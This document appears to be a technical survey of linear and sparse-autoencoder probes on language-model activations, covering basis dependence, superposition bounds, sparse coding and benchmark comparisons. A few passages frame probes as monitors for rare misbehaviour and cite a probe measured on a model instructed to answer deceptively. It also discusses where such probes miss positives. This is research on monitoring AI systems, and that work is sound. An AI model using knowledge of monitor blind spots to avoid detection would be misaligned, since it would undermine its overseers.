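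Methods that favour sparse weights can keep their advantage even when there are more examples than dimensions. Ghosh and colleagues study the case where only s of d coordinates matter, and compare methods by how far a probe's expected logistic loss exceeds the lowest possible value. For rotationally invariant methods, this excess is at least of order (d − 1)/n, where n is the number of examples. A simple method that favours sparse weights reduces it to the order of s·log(d)/n. For d = 4,096 and s = 16, the two numerators are 4,095 and about 133, although the bounds leave out constant factors. Both excesses shrink as n grows, so with enough data the difference may be too small to matter. The result also assumes that inputs are Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, which isn't true of real activations.

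These theorems provide the best theoretical case for SAE probes. If a property depends on a few latents but on thousands of neurons, an L1 probe should need fewer labelled examples on the latents than on the neurons. The lower bounds don't rule this out, because an SAE has already learned its directions from many unlabelled activations. Rotating those activations wouldn't put it at a disadvantage, because every SAE has an equally good counterpart for the rotated activations. We get the counterpart by rotating the encoder's rows, the decoder's directions and the offset b_dec in the same way, which leaves every latent's value and the size of the reconstruction error unchanged.

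An SAE uses the shape of the activation distribution to find directions. If activations were Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, as in Ghosh and colleagues' theorem, the unlabelled data would look the same after every rotation, so it couldn't show which directions matter. Even when an SAE finds recognisable directions, they help with a particular label only if that label depends on few of them.

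### Redundant directions

An overcomplete basis changes penalties in another way. If we first ignore the encoder's nonlinearity, we can write z = Wx, where W has more rows than columns and its columns are linearly independent. A probe with weights v on z has the score vᵀWx, so its weights on x are w = Wᵀv. The probe is still linear in x, so without a penalty, a probe on the raw activations can produce the same scores.

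With a ridge penalty on v, the redundancy matters. Many choices of v produce the same w, and training prefers the one with the smallest penalty, which is v = W(WᵀW)⁻¹w. Its cost is

‖v‖² = wᵀ(WᵀW)⁻¹w.

A probe on z with a ridge penalty is therefore the same as a probe on x with this modified penalty. Suppose W contains x₁ a hundred times and x₂ once. The probe can spread a weight of 1 on x₁ over the hundred copies, 0.01 each, for a total penalty of 100 × 0.01² = 0.01. A weight of 1 on x₂ still has a penalty of 1. The duplicates have the same effect as stretching x₁ by a factor of 10, so the probe will put more weight on x₁ even if both coordinates predict the label equally well.

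Duplicating coordinates doesn't reduce an L1 penalty, since a hundred weights of 0.01 still add up to 1, but adding new directions can. If we add (x₁ + x₂)/√2 to the original coordinates x₁ and x₂, the penalty for the score x₁ + x₂ falls from 2 to 1.41, as it did after the rotation, but the penalty for the score x₁ stays at 1. An overcomplete basis can therefore give many properties a low penalty at once, whereas a rotation lowers the penalty for some properties and raises it for others. However, an overcomplete basis also has more coordinates, some of which will match a small set of training labels by chance.

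### What a nonlinear encoder adds and removes

An SAE probe can learn things that a linear probe on the raw activations x can't, even though the encoder computes the latents from x alone and so can't add information. A linear probe can use only information in a suitable format, and a nonlinear encoder can change the format. This is possible even if the latents are nearly linear functions of x and have lost some of its information, as an imperfect reconstruction would suggest.

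A linear probe on SAE latents can represent some labels that a linear probe on the original activations can't. One example is the label |x| > 1 for a single coordinate x. If x measured how positive a text is, this label would mark strongly emotional texts, whether happy or angry. The label is true at −2 and 2 but false at 0. No linear score wx + b can match it, because the score at 0 is the average of the scores at −2 and 2, so it is positive whenever both of those are. But if an SAE has the latents z₁ = ReLU(x) and z₂ = ReLU(−x), their sum is |x|, so the linear score z₁ + z₂ − 1 is positive exactly when |x| > 1. Trained dictionaries often contain such pairs of latents for opposite directions.

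The encoder can also make a linear property impossible to recover from the latents. With the three directions at 120° from the previous section, the input (1, 0) has the readings 1, −0.5 and −0.5, while (1, 0.2) has the readings 1, −0.33 and −0.67. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so both inputs get the code (1, 0, 0). A raw-activation probe can separate them with the score x₂ − 0.1, but no probe on the latents can, however complex. Each kind of probe can therefore learn some properties that the other can't.

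The reconstruction error is only a rough guide to this loss. With the same three directions, the input d₁ + d₂ has the code (½, ½, 0), and the SAE reconstructs it at half its length. Yet no information is lost, because the two active readings determine both coordinates of the input. In general, small changes to x that are perpendicular to the encoder rows of all the active latents do not change a ReLU code. With 100 active latents and 4,000 dimensions, there are at least 3,900 independent directions of this kind. The loss is harmless if those directions contain only noise, as they would if each activation were a sum of a few features that the SAE had found.

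For a given raw-activation probe w, we can say exactly what a simple imitation on the latents would miss. If we give each latent the weight vᵢ = w·dᵢ, where dᵢ is its decoder direction, and adjust the constant for b_dec, the score is

w·x̂ + b = (w·x + b) − w·(x − x̂).

The imitation's output differs from the original probe's only by the probe's weights applied to the reconstruction error, x − x̂. Because the SAE's loss penalizes squared error, omitting a direction with little variance adds little to the loss, even if that direction predicts the label. Selecting only k latents removes more terms from the imitation.

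In preliminary tests, Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes, while width made little difference. This fits the idea that sparse codes lose useful information, but a higher L0 also changes which latents the SAE learns, so the tests don't isolate the effect of sparsity.

### Pooling over tokens

So far, each input has been a single activation. A prompt has one activation per token, and researchers who want to use all of them must combine them. Averaging is linear, so we can average before or after a change of basis and get the same result. Max pooling, which takes the highest value of each coordinate, is not linear, so pooling before and after the change can give different results.

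Suppose a prompt has two tokens with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). Max pooling gives (1, 1), and rotating this by 45 degrees as before gives (1.41, 0). If we rotate first, the tokens become (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71), and max pooling gives (0.71, 0.71).

Pooling also loses different information in each basis. In this table, the first two prompts have the same pooled vector in the original coordinates, and the first and third do in the rotated coordinates.

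| Tokens in the prompt | Pooled in the original basis | Pooled in the rotated basis |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |

Even an unpenalised linear probe depends on the basis when max pooling comes first, because no probe can undo how the basis affects the pooled values. Flipping a coordinate's sign can also change the result, because pooling then keeps the negative of its lowest value instead of its highest value. Positive rescaling doesn't, because the same token still has the highest value.

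The result of max pooling depends on the basis, which complicates the interpretation of Bricken and colleagues' probes for harmful requests, since they use max-pooled latents. Max pooling the raw activations gives the baseline access to the same tokens, but it takes the maxima along neurons instead of latents. Computing w·x + b for each token and taking the highest score avoids the problem, because neither the scores nor their maximum depends on the basis.

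### Probe families that don't depend on the basis

One could require probes to work equally well in every basis, so that their results describe the network and not a choice of axes. Lee and Kondor (2026) propose this as a general principle in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. They consider two models that give the same output scores for every input, each computing those scores from its final hidden state by a linear map plus constants. Under mild conditions, the two models' final hidden states must be related by an invertible affine map, x′ = Ax + c. Lee and Kondor argue that because the models behave identically, if one kind of probe can find a property in the first model, the same kind of probe should be able to find it in the second.

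They call a linear space V of continuous functions affine-invariant if, for every function f in V and every invertible affine map g, the function f(g(x)) is also in V. To keep the probes simple, they also require V to have finite dimension, so every probe is a weighted sum of functions from one finite list. They prove that the only nonzero spaces that meet both conditions are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Degree 1 gives the linear probes, and degree 2 adds squares and products such as x₁x₂.

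The theorem implies that some change of coordinates takes a linear probe on a fixed set of ReLU latents out of the space of such probes, because that space is finite-dimensional and ReLU isn't a polynomial. This matters little if we know the matrix A, since we can multiply the encoder's weights by A⁻¹ and recover exactly the same latents. The SAE is specific to a particular set of activations, so anyone who changes their coordinates also has to convert the SAE.

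Quadratic probes have a weight for every pair of coordinates, which is too many for most models, so Lee and Kondor look for ways to simplify them. One way is to keep only a few products of coordinates, but the number of products can change with the basis. After the 45-degree rotation, for example, x₁x₂ becomes (u₁² − u₂²)/2, which has two terms instead of one. It is still half the product of two linear scores, u₁ − u₂ and u₁ + u₂. Lee and Kondor therefore limit the number of products of linear scores, known as the rank, which stays the same under any invertible linear map.

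In one test, Lee and Kondor fitted two quadratic probes to artificial data with 64 dimensions and then applied 20 random affine maps. A full quadratic probe, with its weights converted to the new coordinates, reproduced its original scores almost exactly. A probe restricted to 50 terms had an average R² of −18.3, far worse than always predicting the mean, which scores 0. But they kept the same 50 terms and didn't retrain the probe, so the result is more useful as an illustration of the algebra than as a prediction of what a researcher would see in practice.

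A more realistic test used a 29-dimensional projection of activations from the small language model Pythia-70m. Here, Lee and Kondor retrained each probe after each of 20 random changes of basis:

| Probe | Mean AUC | Standard deviation across bases |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.969 | 0.0008 |
| Quadratic, rank 1 | 0.985 | 0.0011 |
| Full quadratic | 0.985 | 0.0040 |
| MLP with a similar number of weights | 0.848 | 0.1883 |

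The linear probe's scores varied slightly, as we would expect with an L2 penalty, which random affine maps don't preserve. The MLP probe's first layer can absorb any invertible matrix, just as a linear probe can, so the same scores are possible in every basis. Its scores must have varied widely because training reached those scores in some bases but not in others.

Lee and Kondor also report a case in which degree 2 helps a great deal. Whether a subject and a verb agree in number depends on two properties together, and neither is informative alone. They trained linear probes for grammatical properties on each word, then combined the two words' scores. Across three Pythia models, a linear combination reached an AUC of 0.73 to 0.76, and a rank-1 quadratic reached 0.90 to 0.96. The full quadratic reached only 0.82 to 0.87 because it overfitted the training data.

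The affine symmetry that motivates the principle is exact only at the final layer. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that the relevant symmetries may be weaker or different deeper inside a network. For example, the axes inside an MLP layer are privileged, and a probe that treats all bases alike ignores that structure. Sparse probing deliberately breaks the principle because it tests whether a property is more concentrated in one basis than in another.

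## Why linear probes can fail when features outnumber dimensions

If an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, it seems natural that a linear probe could read each feature back out of the sum. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that these are two separate claims. Linear representation means that the activation is such a sum:

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

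where m is the number of features and zᵢ is the strength of feature i. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector bᵢ for which bᵢ·x is always within some tolerance ε of zᵢ. Putting the sum into the probe gives

bᵢ·x = zᵢ(bᵢ·dᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ·dⱼ) over all other features j.

The second part is interference from the other features. It is zero if bᵢ is perpendicular to all their directions, even when the feature directions are not perpendicular to each other. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) are far from perpendicular, but the probe vector (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with the first and 0 with the second. Such a probe vector exists for every feature only if the directions are linearly independent, which is impossible with more features than dimensions.

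*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) applies the distinction to individual features. A feature is in linear superposition if some linear decoder recovers it to within a tolerance, and in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder can. One layer could contain features of both kinds.

### Three features in two dimensions

The three directions from the earlier example, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2) and d₃ = (−½, −√3/2), show how a linear probe can fail. Suppose strengths are never negative and at most two features are present at once. Each point in the plane then has exactly one code, because it lies in one of the three 120° wedges between neighbouring directions.

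Take the activation

x = 0.3d₁ + 1.0d₂ = (−0.2, 0.87).

Feature 1 is weakly present in x. In general, it is present in the wedge between d₁ and d₂ and in the wedge between d₁ and d₃, which together cover 240°. A linear probe predicts that the feature is present on one side of a straight line, and no half-plane can match a 240° wedge. For instance, feature 1 is present at (−0.2, 0.87) and at its mirror image (−0.2, −0.87), which is 0.3d₁ + 1.0d₃. The point halfway between them, (−0.2, 0), is 0.2d₂ + 0.2d₃ and doesn't contain feature 1, but any linear probe that gives both outer points a positive score must also give the midpoint a positive score.

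The activation still contains the information. Under the assumptions above, the strength of feature 1 is exactly

z₁ = max(0, x₁ + |x₂|/√3),

which gives −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 for our x. A probe with a hidden layer could learn this formula.

The one-layer SAE encoder from the earlier example also misses feature 1. Its readings for x are −0.2, 0.85 and −0.65, so after ReLU the code is (0, 0.85, 0). Feature 2 alone at strength 0.85 gives the same code, so no probe on these latents can detect feature 1 in x.

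These failures occur only when features appear together. If only one feature is present at a time, the sign of x₁ is enough to detect feature 1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026), a survey of the theory, gives an even smaller case with two features in one dimension. One feature points in the positive direction and the other in the negative direction, so x = z₁ − z₂. As the features become rarer, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) recover almost all the variance of the strengths z₁ and z₂, because the features hardly ever appear together. The best linear readout recovers only half of the variance, however rare the features are, because any linear function of x that responds to one feature also responds to the other.

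### How many dimensions a linear reading needs

If at most k of the m features are active at once, a nonlinear method can recover every feature's strength exactly from a space with on the order of k·log(m/k) dimensions. The method chooses, among all the codes that produce x, the one with the smallest L1 norm. This result comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements.

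Garg and colleagues prove that linear reading needs more. To keep every error below ε for every combination of at most k features, the number of dimensions must be at least of order

(k²/log k)·log(m/k),

and k²·log m is enough. Both requirements grow only with the logarithm of m, so linear reading is compatible with superposition on a huge scale. The main difference is in k, the number of features that can be active together.

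The k² comes from adding up interference. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d. In the worst case, k active features all push a reading the same way, for a total error of about k/√d. Keeping this below ε requires d to be at least about k²/ε². The proof of the lower bound shows that choosing the directions carefully can't avoid this. If d is too small, every large enough group of features contains two where the probe for one responds to the other by more than ε/k. By a counting argument, some probe then responds this strongly to 2k other features. At least k of these responses have the same sign, so an input with those k features at full strength shifts the probe's reading by more than ε.

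Garg and colleagues also state the lower bound for features that are either on or off, where a probe only has to put the two cases on opposite sides of a threshold. Adding a constant and applying a function such as ReLU doesn't help, because neither reverses the order of two of the probe's outputs. So if a feature isn't linearly accessible, a single neuron in the next layer can't reliably detect it either, although several layers together might.

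*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap between linear and non-linear recovery with a million features, 100 of them active at once. With natural logarithms and all constants set to 1, non-linear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical transformer with 4,096 dimensions would be large enough for non-linear recovery but too small for linear recovery.

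These numbers are uncertain, partly because the theorems don't specify the constants. Garg and colleagues' main lower bound also requires ε to be greater than √5·k^1.5/√m. With a million features and 100 active, ε must be above 2.2, which is no restriction on strengths between −1 and 1. They state the on/off version for any k below √m, which would include this case, but the proof uses a lemma that requires k² to be less than m/(4k + 1). With a million features, that condition fails when k is 63 or more. Garg and colleagues say they are mainly interested in much smaller k, of the order of log m. With 10 active features, the main theorem applies for any ε above 0.07, and the two formulas give about 115 and 500 dimensions.

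The bounds also apply to reading all m features from one layer. A network could keep a few important features nearly free of interference and crowd the rest together, so the theorem doesn't imply that a linear probe will fail for any particular property.

### Typical combinations instead of the worst case

Under a worst-case bound, a single bad combination of features counts as a failure, even if it never occurs. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, instead asks how many dimensions are enough to read a given combination correctly with high probability when the feature directions are random. Interference from different features then has random signs and partly cancels, so its typical size is √(k/d) instead of k/√d, and the number of dimensions needed grows with k instead of k².

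Without noise, Vompa's guarantee holds if

d ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2m/δ),

where δ is the allowed chance that any of the m readings is off by ε or more. Suppose that active features have strength 1, so that ε = 0.5 is just enough to tell them from inactive ones, and let δ be 1%. A million features with 100 active then need about 15,300 dimensions. With the constants in Garg and colleagues' proof, the corresponding guarantee for every combination needs about 2.2 million dimensions, more than the number of features. Vompa's result therefore softens the worst-case requirement a great deal. Even so, at 4,096 dimensions it covers only about 26 active features. More might work in practice, since the formula gives a sufficient number of dimensions and not a necessary one.

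The two results are compatible. Shi and colleagues point out that bounds often seem to conflict because they assume different decoders, distributions of feature strengths or permitted errors. A high-probability guarantee may be enough for a monitor that has to work on most inputs. It is less reassuring about rare combinations of features, because the probability in Vompa's theorem also covers the random choice of directions. A trained network has one fixed set of directions, so a combination that causes a large error will cause it every time.

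Real feature directions are also unlikely to be random. Vompa's example is that "Christmas" and "December" may have similar directions, which makes them easier to read linearly when they occur together but doesn't help with "Christmas in July". Vompa describes the link between the theorem and how language models work as speculative.

### Sparse coding for each input

Per-sample sparse coding replaces the trained encoder with a search. For each activation x, it looks for the code z that minimises

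½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the columns of D are the dictionary directions and λ sets the strength of the L1 penalty. A standard algorithm for this is FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. It starts from z = 0 and repeats three operations:

1. Compute the part of x that the current code leaves unexplained, r = x − Dz.
2. Take the reading of r along each direction, multiply it by a step size η, and add it to the code.
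3. Move every value in the code towards zero by ηλ, and set it to zero if it would cross.

FISTA also adds momentum to speed up the search. The table shows the version without momentum for x = (−0.2, 0.87), with η = ⅔, a negligible λ, and negative values set to zero.

| Step | Readings of the unexplained part | Code after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.20, 0.85, −0.65) | (0, 0.57, 0) |
| 2 | (0.08, 0.28, −0.37) | (0.06, 0.76, 0) |
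| 3 | (0.12, 0.12, −0.24) | (0.14, 0.84, 0) |
| 10 | (0.01, 0.01, −0.01) | (0.29, 0.99, 0) |

The first step uses the same readings as the SAE encoder and also misses feature 1. But once the algorithm subtracts part of feature 2, the reading for feature 1 becomes positive, and the code approaches the correct values, (0.3, 1.0, 0). A one-layer encoder can't make this correction because it has no second step.

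The L1 penalty shrinks the values here too. For a small positive λ, the search ends at (0.3 − 2λ, 1 − 2λ, 0), so λ = 0.1 gives (0.1, 0.8, 0), and any λ above 0.15 removes feature 1.

Exact recovery also requires that no other code with at most k active features produces the same x. Two such codes differ in at most 2k places. If the dictionary has the restricted isometry property for 2k active weights, it can't map their difference to zero, so different codes produce different activations. Random directions have this property with high probability when there are on the order of k·log(m/k) dimensions. The three directions in the plane lack it, so their codes are unique only because we ruled out negative strengths.

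The amortisation gap is the difference between the code that a trained encoder returns and the best sparse code for the same input. "Amortisation" refers to doing the work of the search once, during training, so that each later input needs only one pass through the encoder. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation.

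O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a standard SAE encoder, with one linear map and one non-linear function, must get the wrong code for some inputs if two or more features can be active at once. This holds even when the dictionary has the restricted isometry property. The encoder's readings are all linear functions of the same few activation coordinates, and applying a function to them doesn't make the encoder flexible enough to avoid these errors. Like Garg and colleagues' lower bound, the proof covers all combinations of up to k features. It doesn't establish how many inputs get the wrong code or how large the errors are.

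### Training on some combinations and testing on others

Barin-Pacela and colleagues suggest that the gap matters most under distribution shift, when features appear in combinations that were absent from training. In the three-feature example, suppose the training data contain features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. The label is whether z₁ is above 0.5. The linear score

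x₁ + x₂/√3 − 0.5

is perfect on the training data. It equals z₁ − 0.5 for the first pair and is always negative for the second. For features 1 and 3 together, however, it equals z₁ − z₃ − 0.5, so feature 3 hides feature 1. If the strengths are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the probe misses three quarters of the positive examples of the new pair, and its accuracy is 62.5%. Barin-Pacela and colleagues derive a general formula for a similar arrangement, in which every error is also a missed positive. If feature 1 stood for something dangerous, these would be failures to raise the alarm.

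The larger experiments use between 50 and 10,000 features with random directions, with up to k active at once at strengths between 0 and 1. The label is again whether z₁ is above 0.5. When feature 1 is active, the other active features come only from the first half of the feature list in the training data, and only from the second half in the out-of-distribution test. The features in the second half also appear in the training data, but never with feature 1.

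The experiments compare four ways to obtain the inputs for a logistic probe:

- The oracle runs FISTA with the true dictionary.
- DL-FISTA learns a dictionary without labels. It alternates between finding codes with FISTA and updating the directions to reduce the reconstruction error.
- The SAEs, which include ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK versions, learn a dictionary and an encoder together.
- The linear baseline first uses ridge regression to predict the true strength of every feature from the activations.

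Unlike an ordinary probe, the linear baseline learns from the true strengths of all the features, which gives it an advantage. Its final score is still linear in x.

With 10 active features and 5,000 training examples, the oracle's out-of-distribution accuracy was about 0.97 at every size, so superposition alone doesn't make the task impossible. With up to 500 features, DL-FISTA reached 0.92 and the linear baseline reached 0.83. The SAE codes had no consistent advantage over the raw activations at any size.

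As the number of features grew, DL-FISTA lost its lead and fell behind the linear baseline. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also matched each coordinate of the learned code with a true feature and averaged the correlations. An average of 1 means perfect recovery, and DL-FISTA's fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 features. It was about as low on familiar combinations of features as on new ones, which suggests that the method failed to learn the features themselves, not just to recombine them.

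More training data helped DL-FISTA in a smaller problem with 100 features and 47 dimensions. Its average correlation rose from about 0.5 with 100 training examples to 0.98 with 1,000. With 1,000 examples, its out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.88, compared with 0.68 for the linear baseline. The ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at a correlation of 0.35 to 0.45, and the JumpReLU SAE got worse with more data.

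### The dictionary or the encoder

An SAE could fail because its directions are wrong or because its encoder uses good directions badly. To test which, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each trained SAE's dictionary and replaced only its encoder with FISTA. The average correlation stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, while DL-FISTA, with its own dictionary, reached 0.75 to 0.95. If the encoder were the main problem, replacing it should have brought the result close to the oracle's. The replacement also didn't consistently improve out-of-distribution accuracy.

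Barin-Pacela and colleagues then compared the learned directions with the true ones. With 100 features, DL-FISTA's directions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 with the true ones, while most SAEs' directions were further off. With 5,000 features, both methods scored only about 0.2 to 0.35. The SAE directions already had the correct lengths, and adjusting them made no difference. They conclude that dictionary learning is the bottleneck, since even an accurate search can't find a feature whose direction is missing from the dictionary.

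The evidence for this is strong at large sizes, but it doesn't rule out the encoder as part of the problem. The appendix reports that running FISTA on the SAE's dictionary consistently improved on the SAE encoder, especially on new combinations, which fits poorly with the main text. The choice of penalty, λ, may partly explain the discrepancy. With the best λ and 5,000 features, replacing the encoder with FISTA raised the average correlation from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs, though this was still far below the oracle.

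The TopK SAE is also an exception at small sizes. With 100 features, its directions had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, but only about half of the latents its encoder activated were correct, so the encoder was clearly part of the problem. With 5,000 features, only 3% of the active latents were correct, but the directions were so poor that this is weak evidence about the encoder.

A separate test with three features suggests that the encoder's training data is a source of error. Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a layer of 256 units to an SAE's encoder. The encoder then recovered the feature strengths almost perfectly for combinations it had seen, but assigned the held-out combination to features that had appeared together in training. A more flexible encoder can close the amortisation gap on familiar inputs without closing it on new ones. FISTA avoids this problem because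 it has no encoder to train, although its dictionary still depends on the training data.

### Results on Pythia and Gemma

Nobody knows the true dictionary of a real language model, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues could only compare probes on labelled tasks. They used eight text-classification datasets from SAEBench and repeated each comparison with three random seeds. The Pythia-70M dictionaries had 2,048 directions for 512 dimensions, and the Gemma-2-2B dictionaries had 16,384 directions.

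| Input to the probe | Gemma-2-2B, accuracy ± standard error | Pythia-70M, accuracy ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| DL-FISTA codes | 95.79 ± 0.06 | 92.38 ± 0.07 |
| Raw activations | 95.62 ± 0.04 | 92.21 ± 0.16 |
| SAE codes | 94.63 ± 0.05 | 92.21 ± 0.02 |

The two columns give different measures of error because a corrigendum changed the Gemma results from standard deviations to standard errors, which are smaller. It also added the missing error for the raw activations and corrected the highlighting. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say these changes don't affect their conclusions.

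On Gemma, DL-FISTA beat the SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.31 to 2.24 percentage points. If the two methods were equally good, DL-FISTA would win all eight only about once in 256 tries. Its advantage over raw activations is much less certain. It averages 0.17 points, and DL-FISTA won on six of the eight datasets. An equally good method would win at least six by chance about one time in seven.

The difference on Pythia is also 0.17 points. With 1,000 test examples per dataset, that is equivalent to about 14 examples in 8,000. The difference is about as large as the standard deviation of the raw-activation result, which is itself only a rough estimate from three seeds. The seeds also don't measure how much the result would change with other datasets or test examples. These results show that sparse coding can match raw activations, but not that it reliably beats them.

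The results don't show why DL-FISTA did better than the SAE on Gemma, because the two methods differ in both the dictionary and the way they compute codes. On Pythia, the training data was only 50,000 tokens, whereas researchers have used billions for other SAEs, so the comparison may not be good evidence about SAEs trained at full scale.

Better inference also gave mixed results in Vompa's tests on other models. The tests measured how much a model's prediction loss rose when an SAE's reconstruction replaced the activations. On Qwen3-4B, a standard TopK SAE raised the loss by 0.100. An SAE that picks one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next raised it by 0.041. Another SAE, which repeatedly corrects a whole TopK code, raised it by 0.098 with 4 corrections and by 0.132 with 16. On CLIP, an image model, both alternatives did better than TopK. Vompa suggests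 that picking latents one at a time suits language models because a few of their latents have much larger values than the rest.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues present their work partly as an explanation of Kantamneni and colleagues' finding that SAE probes did worse than raw-activation probes under distribution shift. But their tests on Pythia and Gemma contain no distribution shift, because the training and test texts come from the same datasets. They acknowledge this and note that no public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts in natural text. Their evidence that sparse coding generalizes better to new combinations therefore comes only from artificial data.

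## Sparse autoencoder probes against ordinary probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues evaluated SAEs by testing whether a probe on the latents classifies text better than a probe on the raw activations. They hypothesised that latents provide a useful inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others. If each latent stands for a recognisable concept, there are fewer wrong solutions to rule out when a probe is limited to a few latents. This should help most when training data are scarce, unbalanced, partly mislabelled or different from the test data.

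### The tasks and the probes

The study uses 113 yes-or-no tasks. Some depend on the model's knowledge, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a place is in Manhattan. Others concern the text itself, such as whether it is spam or contains the phrase "living room". Kantamneni and colleagues also included tasks they expected to be hard, such as whether a headline ran on the front page and whether one sentence follows logically from another. The prompts range from 5 to 1,024 tokens.

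The main experiments use the last-token activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The SAE probes are the ones described earlier, with 16 or 128 latents selected by the difference in class means. SAEs of three widths (about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents) give six SAE probes in all. Five methods on the raw activations serve as baselines:

- logistic regression with an L2 penalty
- logistic regression on up to 100 principal components
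- k-nearest neighbours, which goes by the labels of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees
- an MLP with one to three hidden layers

Each method has ten settings to choose from, such as penalty strengths or numbers of neighbours. Plain logistic regression was most often the best baseline.

The researchers picked layer 20 because the baselines did best there. This may put the SAE probes at a disadvantage, since some concepts may be concentrated in fewer latents at another layer. The researchers also looked at test results when choosing SAEs and values of k, which gives the SAE probes a small advantage. They acknowledge this leak and consider it slight.

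### The quiver of arrows

With so many probes and tasks, some SAE probe will beat the baselines somewhere by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues guard against this with their "quiver of arrows" test, in which each arrow is a probing method. For each task, they choose the baseline with the highest validation AUC and record its AUC on separate test data. They then add the SAE probes and choose again. The change in test AUC is what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available.

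Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Method | Validation AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on raw activations | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| MLP on raw activations | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| SAE probe | 0.91 | 0.87 |

Without the SAE probe, we would choose logistic regression and get a test AUC of 0.89. With it, we would choose the SAE probe and get 0.87, which is 0.02 lower. If we compared the best test scores instead, we would find 0.90 in both cases and miss the loss. Adding a method cannot lower the best test score, so even a useless method would seem to help on some of the 113 tasks.

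Kantamneni and colleagues point out a drawback of the quiver test. Adding six SAE probes gives six more chances of a lucky validation score, and a lucky probe will tend to do worse on the test data. But they also compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, and the SAE probe still did worse on average.

### Plentiful, balanced data

Under standard conditions, each probe had up to 1,024 training examples. In the quiver test, an SAE probe was selected for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly when SAE probes were available.

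The paper also lists separate scores for 46 tasks, which allow a direct comparison between logistic regression on the raw activations and an SAE probe with 128 latents. The SAE probe won only one of them, a test of whether answers to common-sense questions are right. These are five of the 46:

| Task | Raw activations, AUC | SAE latents, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer to a common-sense question | 0.695 | 0.708 |
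| Text contains "living room" | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Athlete plays basketball | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| Headline is about Iran | 0.991 | 0.947 |
| Two sentences mean the same | 0.891 | 0.823 |

The last row shows the largest gap of the 46, and the average gap is about 0.015. On 21 of the tasks, the raw-activation probe already had an AUC of at least 0.99, so no other probe could have beaten it by much. An advantage is therefore hard to detect under standard conditions, and the authors didn't expect to find one.

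The SAE probes may have done worse because the encoder discards information. As shown earlier, a raw-activation probe's score splits exactly into a part from the SAE's reconstruction and a part from the reconstruction error. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measured both parts for an existing probe, on a model that had been told to answer deceptively. The probe's margin on the raw activations was 3.84, of which 1.00 (26%) came from the reconstruction and the rest from the error. A new probe trained on the latents could do better because its weights would be fitted to them, but it couldn't recover information the encoder had discarded.

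### Scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data

Kantamneni and colleagues tested data scarcity by training probes on 20 sample sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples, and class imbalance by varying the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Adding SAE probes to the quiver of candidate probes brought no meaningful average gain at any sample size or class ratio. SAE probes were selected for up to 40 tasks, so they could have raised the average.

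The results for very small samples are especially informative. With a handful of examples, many methods separate the validation data perfectly, and the researchers broke such ties in favour of the SAE probe, so the test comes close to comparing SAE probes directly with ordinary ones in the conditions where a basis of concepts should have helped most.

Ng's theorem guarantees L1 probes an advantage only if the label depends on few coordinates, and a label such as "front-page headline" may not correspond to a few latents. The SAE probe also has to find the relevant latents, and with ten training examples and 131,000 latents, many irrelevant ones will differ between the classes by chance.

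The study ranks latents by the difference in class means, which favours those with large values and may also have worsened the results of the smaller SAE probes. According to *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026), Kantamneni and colleagues found that correcting for scale improved probes with fewer than 32 latents, while the simple ranking was good enough for larger ones. The results with k = 16 may therefore understate how well 16 latents can perform, but the ranking doesn't explain the results with k = 128.

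Tyagi and Heimersheim studied a more extreme class imbalance, closer to what a monitor for rare misbehaviour would face. They trained several kinds of probe, including SAE probes with 1,024 latents, on 1 to 10 spam emails and 1,750 legitimate ones. For the five best probes, using all the legitimate emails instead of only as many as there were spam emails raised the AUC by 0.045 on average. This average doesn't separate SAE probes from the others, so it supports keeping the extra negative examples but not choosing any particular basis.

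To test the effect of label noise, Kantamneni and colleagues flipped up to half of the training labels. The quiver test doesn't work here because the validation labels are noisy too, so they compared logistic regression with one SAE probe (width 16,000, k = 128). The SAE probe did better in many individual cases but not on average.

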